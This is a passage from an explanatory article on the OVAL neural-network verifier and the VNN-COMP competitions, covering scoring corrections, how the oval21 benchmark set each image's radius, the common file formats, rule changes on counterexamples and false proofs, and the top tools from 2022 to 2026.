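Loading software and connecting to a GPU can take several seconds, which would distort the results on instances that take less than a second. The organisers therefore ran each tool on trivial networks and subtracted its shortest time from all its running times. For OVAL this was 5.1 seconds. ERAN's developers had shortened its start-up on the acasxu and eran benchmarks, where it didn't use the GPU, so its shortest time was 3.7 seconds. On the other benchmarks it needed 7.1 seconds to start, so the correction left 3.4 seconds of start-up in its running times, and it lost speed bonuses.

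After presenting the results, the organisers heard from tool authors and added a second calculation, described on VNN-COMP's scoring page, with separate corrections for ERAN's two modes. The second calculation raised ERAN's total from 581.1 to 643.4 and lowered OVAL's by 0.2. Under the original correction, the order of the two tools could also depend on how the organisers judged conflicting answers, so they awarded two third places.

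ERAN has the better claim to third place because the separate corrections match how it ran. The totals were also sensitive to small differences in time, since ERAN could gain 62 points from 3.4 seconds.

The winner on mnistfc was also in doubt. SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* names VeriNet as the winner, and the award certificate VNN-COMP (2021) gave alpha-beta-CROWN doesn't list that benchmark among the tool's wins. But the final report puts alpha-beta-CROWN first, with VeriNet at 92.7.

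### How much the ranking can bear

A tool's total score depends heavily on how many benchmarks it can enter. nnenum won acasxu outright but entered only three scored benchmarks and finished eighth overall. Brix and colleagues acknowledge this bias and defend it as an incentive to build tools that people can easily apply to new problems, though they worry that it may discourage new teams. Their defence is reasonable for someone choosing a general-purpose verifier, but the total understates how useful OVAL would be to someone with a plain convolutional ReLU network, who doesn't need the support for residual layers and sigmoids that OVAL lacks.

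Scaling every benchmark to 100 also gives some instances far more weight than others. Ten points added 6.1 to a tool's total on oval21 but only 0.5 on acasxu. OVAL gained 11 points over alpha-beta-CROWN on oval21 from speed bonuses alone, nearly as much as the 12.4 it lost on mnistfc, where alpha-beta-CROWN solved twelve more instances.

Teams could also tune their tools for each benchmark to show the best their methods could do, so the 2021 scores reflect settings chosen by each tool's own developers. The organisers encouraged those who proposed benchmarks to supply a script for generating new instances, to keep teams from tuning too closely to the published ones. But a user with a new network would have to find good settings alone, which Brix and colleagues warn can be very hard without detailed knowledge of the tool.

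The choice of hardware may have helped OVAL. Organisers wanted machines of equal cost, but the GPU machine's weak CPUs held back tools that relied on both kinds of processor, a problem ERAN's developers reported. OVAL did most of its work on the GPU and didn't depend on an external CPU solver. Several teams told the organisers that their tools would run faster on a machine with both a strong CPU and a strong GPU, and Bak and colleagues proposed a wider choice of machines for later years.

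ERAN also did more work for each proof. It was the only entrant whose arithmetic accounted for rounding errors, at least until it called Gurobi. This required four times as many operations, in a number format that can be up to 16 times slower on some GPUs. OVAL used ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so part of its speed advantage over ERAN came from proving something slightly weaker. The scoring gave no credit for ERAN's stronger guarantee.

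None of the answers from OVAL or the other three leading tools counted as wrong, which is good evidence that they were all right but doesn't prove it. Tools didn't have to supply their counterexamples in 2021, so the organisers could only compare answers. For the published benchmark scores, they counted a tool's answer as wrong if it disagreed with all the others, and ignored the instance if only two tools had answered and they disagreed. They also considered a majority vote. Bak and colleagues admit that under either rule the tool in the minority might have been correct. If OVAL alone solved an instance, the organisers had no other answer to compare with its own.

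The penalty for wrong answers was also weaker than it looks, because a benchmark score couldn't fall below zero. Marabou gave 26 answers on verivital that counted as wrong, which would otherwise have left it with −2,260 points there. Instead it lost only the points it might have earned on verivital, and it still finished fifth overall.

A separate comparison supports a cautious reading of the ranking. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues compared BaDNB, the Oxford group's system from earlier in 2021, with Beta-CROWN on CIFAR-10 networks. They found no single best verifier, even among GPU-based methods, because different tools did well on different problems. They recommend running several verifiers in parallel or choosing one to suit the problem.

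## What did the competition and OVAL's methods leave behind?

OVAL last entered VNN-COMP in 2021, but researchers kept using its team's benchmarks, and the winning tool still builds on the branch-and-bound framework from the group's early papers. The organisers did most of the work on the common file formats and the testing system.

### A separate radius for each image

Robustness benchmarks often use one radius for every image. At that radius, some images are so easy that every verifier proves them robust, and others are so hard that no verifier finishes on them in time. Neither kind helps to compare tools. The Oxford group therefore gave each image its own radius, first in oval20, its dataset for the 2020 competition, and then in oval21.

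Bak and colleagues describe the procedure for oval21. For each image, a binary search over radii up to 16/255 finds the largest one at which MI-FGSM, the attack OVAL uses, fails to find a counterexample. A second binary search finds the smallest radius at which a fast bounding method fails to prove robustness. With $\epsilon_{lb}$ as the smaller result and $\epsilon_{ub}$ as the larger, the benchmark uses

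$$\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\epsilon_{lb} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\epsilon_{ub}.$$

If the bounds become too loose for a proof at 2/255 and the attack fails up to 5/255, the radius is 4/255. Neither method gives an answer at that radius, so a verifier has to search.

The group did this for ten images on each of its Base, Wide and Deep networks. At 720 seconds each, the 30 instances use exactly the six hours that the organisers allowed for a benchmark. In 2021, OVAL and alpha-beta-CROWN solved only 14 of the 30.

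Two methods set the difficulty of these instances: an attack that OVAL chose and a bounding method from the alpha-beta-CROWN researchers. A tool that works differently might therefore solve some of them easily. Excluding every instance the attack can break also leaves few known counterexamples, and the leading tools found only two.

The oval21 networks are also small, and their training for robustness tends to make proofs easier. Brix and colleagues point out that even fairly small networks can be intractable to verify without much regularisation of this kind, so good results on oval21 may not carry over to ordinary networks of the same size.

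### Later work on oval20 and oval21

The 2020 dataset had few outside users at first. In 2021 the OVAL team listed nine papers that had used versions of it. Seven were by the Oxford group itself, and the other two were by researchers behind alpha-beta-CROWN, the group's strongest competitor.

The same competitor later made much of the benchmarks obsolete. The 2022 paper on general cutting planes introduces GCP-CROWN, an extension of Beta-CROWN, and reports that it solved all of oval20 and proved twice as many oval21 instances as the best tool of 2021. That would be about 22 of the 30 instances, since the paper credits OVAL with 11 proofs.

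A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for the real network but excludes part of the relaxation. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 0.6 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the outputs of the two ReLUs. At $x = 0.5$ the triangles allow $y_1 = 0.75$ and $y_2 = 0$, which gives the bound of −0.15. In the real network, however, $y_1 - y_2$ never exceeds 0.5, because it is zero for negative $x$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, and then falls. Adding the inequality $y_1 - y_2 \le 0.5$ raises the bound to 0.1, which proves the property without any split.

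In this example, finding the inequality is as hard as solving the problem. For larger networks, GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver, and one cut can tighten the bounds of many subproblems. MN-BaB, a verifier from ETH Zurich that came second in 2022, also adds constraints that link several neurons. Brix and colleagues trace the use of such constraints in the competition to ERAN's 2021 entry rather than to OVAL. OVAL's Active Set method tightens the relaxation of one ReLU at a time.

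By 2024 alpha-beta-CROWN could also derive cuts from its own search, without an external solver. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) includes the team's description of this method, BICCOS. For instance, if the search has ruled out every counterexample with one ReLU on and another off, the program can exclude that combination from the remaining subproblems.

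The scored benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 no longer include oval21 under its own name. Some of its instances still appear in relusplitter, a benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that makes old problems harder. According to Ladner and colleagues, it rewrites a network to compute the same function with more ambiguous ReLUs. For example, a ReLU whose input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3 outputs $z$. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z) + 2$ has the same value, but both of its ReLUs are ambiguous.

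Many competition instances are still easy. In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then two quick bounding methods, with no branch and bound. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, although 14 of its answers counted as wrong.

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark that controls difficulty by running time. He ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and it timed out on 2,994 of them. For each network, Kaulen chose four properties that took less than 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that timed out. The aim is similar to that of oval21, but the benchmark's description doesn't credit oval21.

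This benchmark does have a documented link to the Oxford group, because its networks use MTL-IBP, a method for training networks that are easier to verify. De Palma, Bunel and Kumar published the method in 2024 with Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Robert Stanforth and Alessio Lomuscio, one of VeriNet's developers.

### Common formats

In 2021 the organisers began to require two file formats, which let any tool read any team's problems. ONNX stores a network as a series of operations with their weights, whatever software its developers used to train it. VNN-LIB stores the property. It describes a counterexample, so the worked example looks roughly like this, after two lines that declare the variables:

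```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The first two lines limit the input, and the third requires the output to be zero or negative. A verifier returns "sat" if some input meets all three conditions and "unsat" if none does, so "unsat" means the verifier has proved the property. For an image classifier with ten classes, the last condition becomes a list of nine alternatives, one for each wrong class that could score highest.

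OVAL's developers adopted these formats, and OVAL's code page describes a script that reads them. The model for VNN-LIB came from outside OVAL, and VNN-COMP's 2025 website compares the format to SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. The website credits that kind of standardisation with progress in other fields.

Both ONNX and VNN-LIB had limitations. ONNX couldn't store sparse matrices directly, so in 2021 one database network took up 336.5 MB as a full matrix but 790 kB after compression. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, and each team wrote its own parser, so the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. It also couldn't express some properties, such as those with trigonometric functions, so one power-grid benchmark had to include these functions in the network itself.

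Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on *vnn-list*, a mailing list for the field, in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar and can describe properties that involve several networks, or one network applied to several inputs. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and four in the second track used only version 2.0.

### Automated tests and stricter rules

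In 2021 the organisers installed each tool by hand, often after exchanging messages with its developers to fix problems. In 2022 they automated this. A team entered the address of its code on a website, which started a cloud machine, installed the tool and ran the chosen benchmarks. Teams could follow the output live and repeat the test for free as often as they liked.

The organisers also added a machine with 32 virtual CPUs and a GPU, at about the same price as the others. This addressed the complaint from 2021 that the GPU machine's CPUs were too weak. Ten of the 13 tools in the 2026 results used the new machine. By then the cost of running so many tools had become a problem, and the organisers published the testing system so that teams could run it on their own servers.

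The organisers also changed the scoring so that, from 2022, every correct answer earned 10 points, even if a simple attack could find the counterexample. From 2023, they gave no bonus for speed and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 points to 150. Without speed bonuses, OVAL would have tied with alpha-beta-CROWN on oval21 in 2021 and finished behind it on cifar2020, losing both of its outright wins.

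The most important change was that, from 2022, a tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample or its answer counted as wrong. When tools disagreed, the organisers no longer had to guess which was right by comparing answers.

False proofs are harder to detect. On oval21 in 2021, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, received credit for 16 proofs, four more than OVAL. Its final score of −31 points implies that it also gave two wrong answers, presumably on the two instances for which other tools had found counterexamples. Under the newer rules, a false proof can still earn full points if nobody finds a counterexample.

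Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported another problem, which was that rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one machine but not on another. They published one ranking with no tolerance and one that allowed an error of $10^{-6}$. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place between the two rankings.

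A tolerance can make two opposite answers count as correct. Suppose an output must be positive and its true minimum is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A proof that the output is always positive is correct, but with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the input that gives the minimum also counts as a violation. In 2026 the organisers therefore checked the input limits exactly and recomputed each output with fixed software. A tool still received points for a counterexample whose output missed the condition by up to $10^{-4}$, but the organisers didn't use such a counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

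Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked as wrong in 2026. Agate, a new tool with a bug that produced invalid counterexamples, had 955. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and even alpha-beta-CROWN had one. These figures include missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false.

Some false proofs come from the software that a verifier relies on. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* describes an error that the alpha-beta-CROWN team found in Marabou. On one benchmark, Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed when there was one.

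Two newer benchmarks test for such errors. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, half of which have a counterexample. In the long run, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### GPUs and branch and bound

Brix and colleagues report that the leading tools used CPUs in 2020, but three of the top four used GPUs in 2021, and all of the top three did in 2022. The top two tools in 2021 and the top three in 2022 all used branch and bound.

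The move to GPUs was less steady after that. Tools running on CPUs took second and third place in both 2023 and 2024, but in 2026 the top eight teams all chose a machine with a GPU. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools still use a GPU to combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation, the family of methods that includes CROWN and Beta-CROWN.

OVAL's part in this is clearest for branch and bound. The alpha-beta-CROWN team cited the Oxford "unified view" paper for its tool's branch and bound in 2021 and again in 2026. Brix and colleagues cite the group's 2020 journal paper when they explain the success of branch and bound. The Beta-CROWN researchers borrowed FSB for their experiments, but the alpha-beta-CROWN team doesn't name the branching rule its tool uses for ReLUs in its competition descriptions.

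OVAL also borrowed from a rival when it used Beta-CROWN in 2021. Oxford's bounding method, Lagrangian decomposition, had less visible influence. Brix and colleagues don't cite it among the GPU methods for approximately solving linear programs. The group's 2020 GPU solver came before the first alpha-beta-CROWN entry, but its rivals didn't necessarily get the idea from Oxford. CROWN dates from 2018 and has its own line of development, and ERAN's developers also had a GPU method by 2021.

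The competition's own influence is harder to judge. It gave teams GPU machines and rewarded them for solving more instances in a fixed time, which favours methods that run in parallel. But several groups were already publishing GPU methods, and there is no comparable field without a competition. The evidence of influence is stronger for file formats, because teams had to support them to enter.

### The competitions after 2021

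OVAL does not appear in any list of entrants from 2022 to 2026. The table lists each year's top three tools and the type of machine each one used. For 2024 to 2026 it shows the main track, because the organisers added a separate track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include.

| Year | Tools | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | alpha-beta-CROWN (GPU) | MN-BaB (GPU) | VeriNet (GPU) |
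| 2023 | 7 | alpha-beta-CROWN (GPU) | Marabou (CPU) | PyRAT (CPU) |
| 2024 | 8 | alpha-beta-CROWN (GPU) | PyRAT (CPU) | Marabou (CPU) |
| 2025 | 7 | alpha-beta-CROWN (GPU) | NeuralSAT (GPU) | PyRAT (CPU) |
| 2026 | 13 | alpha-beta-CROWN (GPU) | Vibecheck (GPU) | PyRAT (GPU) |

The organisers don't explain in their reports why OVAL stopped competing. Kumar left Oxford's faculty in 2021, which may be part of the reason. Other strong tools left too. ERAN did not return in 2022, and VeriNet was gone by 2023, which left alpha-beta-CROWN as the only one of the top four from 2021 still competing.

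OVAL's code is still public, but its installation instructions are for Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023. This suggests that nobody has maintained the code closely, though it may have had occasional fixes.

To compete now, OVAL would also need to support a much wider variety of networks, including vision transformers and object detectors as well as residual networks. The largest network in the competition had about 856,000 parameters in 2020, 42 million in 2021 (most of them zero) and 138 million in 2022. The last of these, an image classifier called VGG-16, was still the largest in 2026. Size would be a lesser obstacle for OVAL than variety, because size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, and some VGG-16 instances change only a single pixel.

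But building a broad verifier has become much easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second to alpha-beta-CROWN in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to 2,344.0 and 3,108 solved instances to 3,164, and none of its answers were marked wrong. It combines several established bounding methods with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". Years of published methods and public test problems probably made this possible, though the 2026 report doesn't measure how much each contributed.
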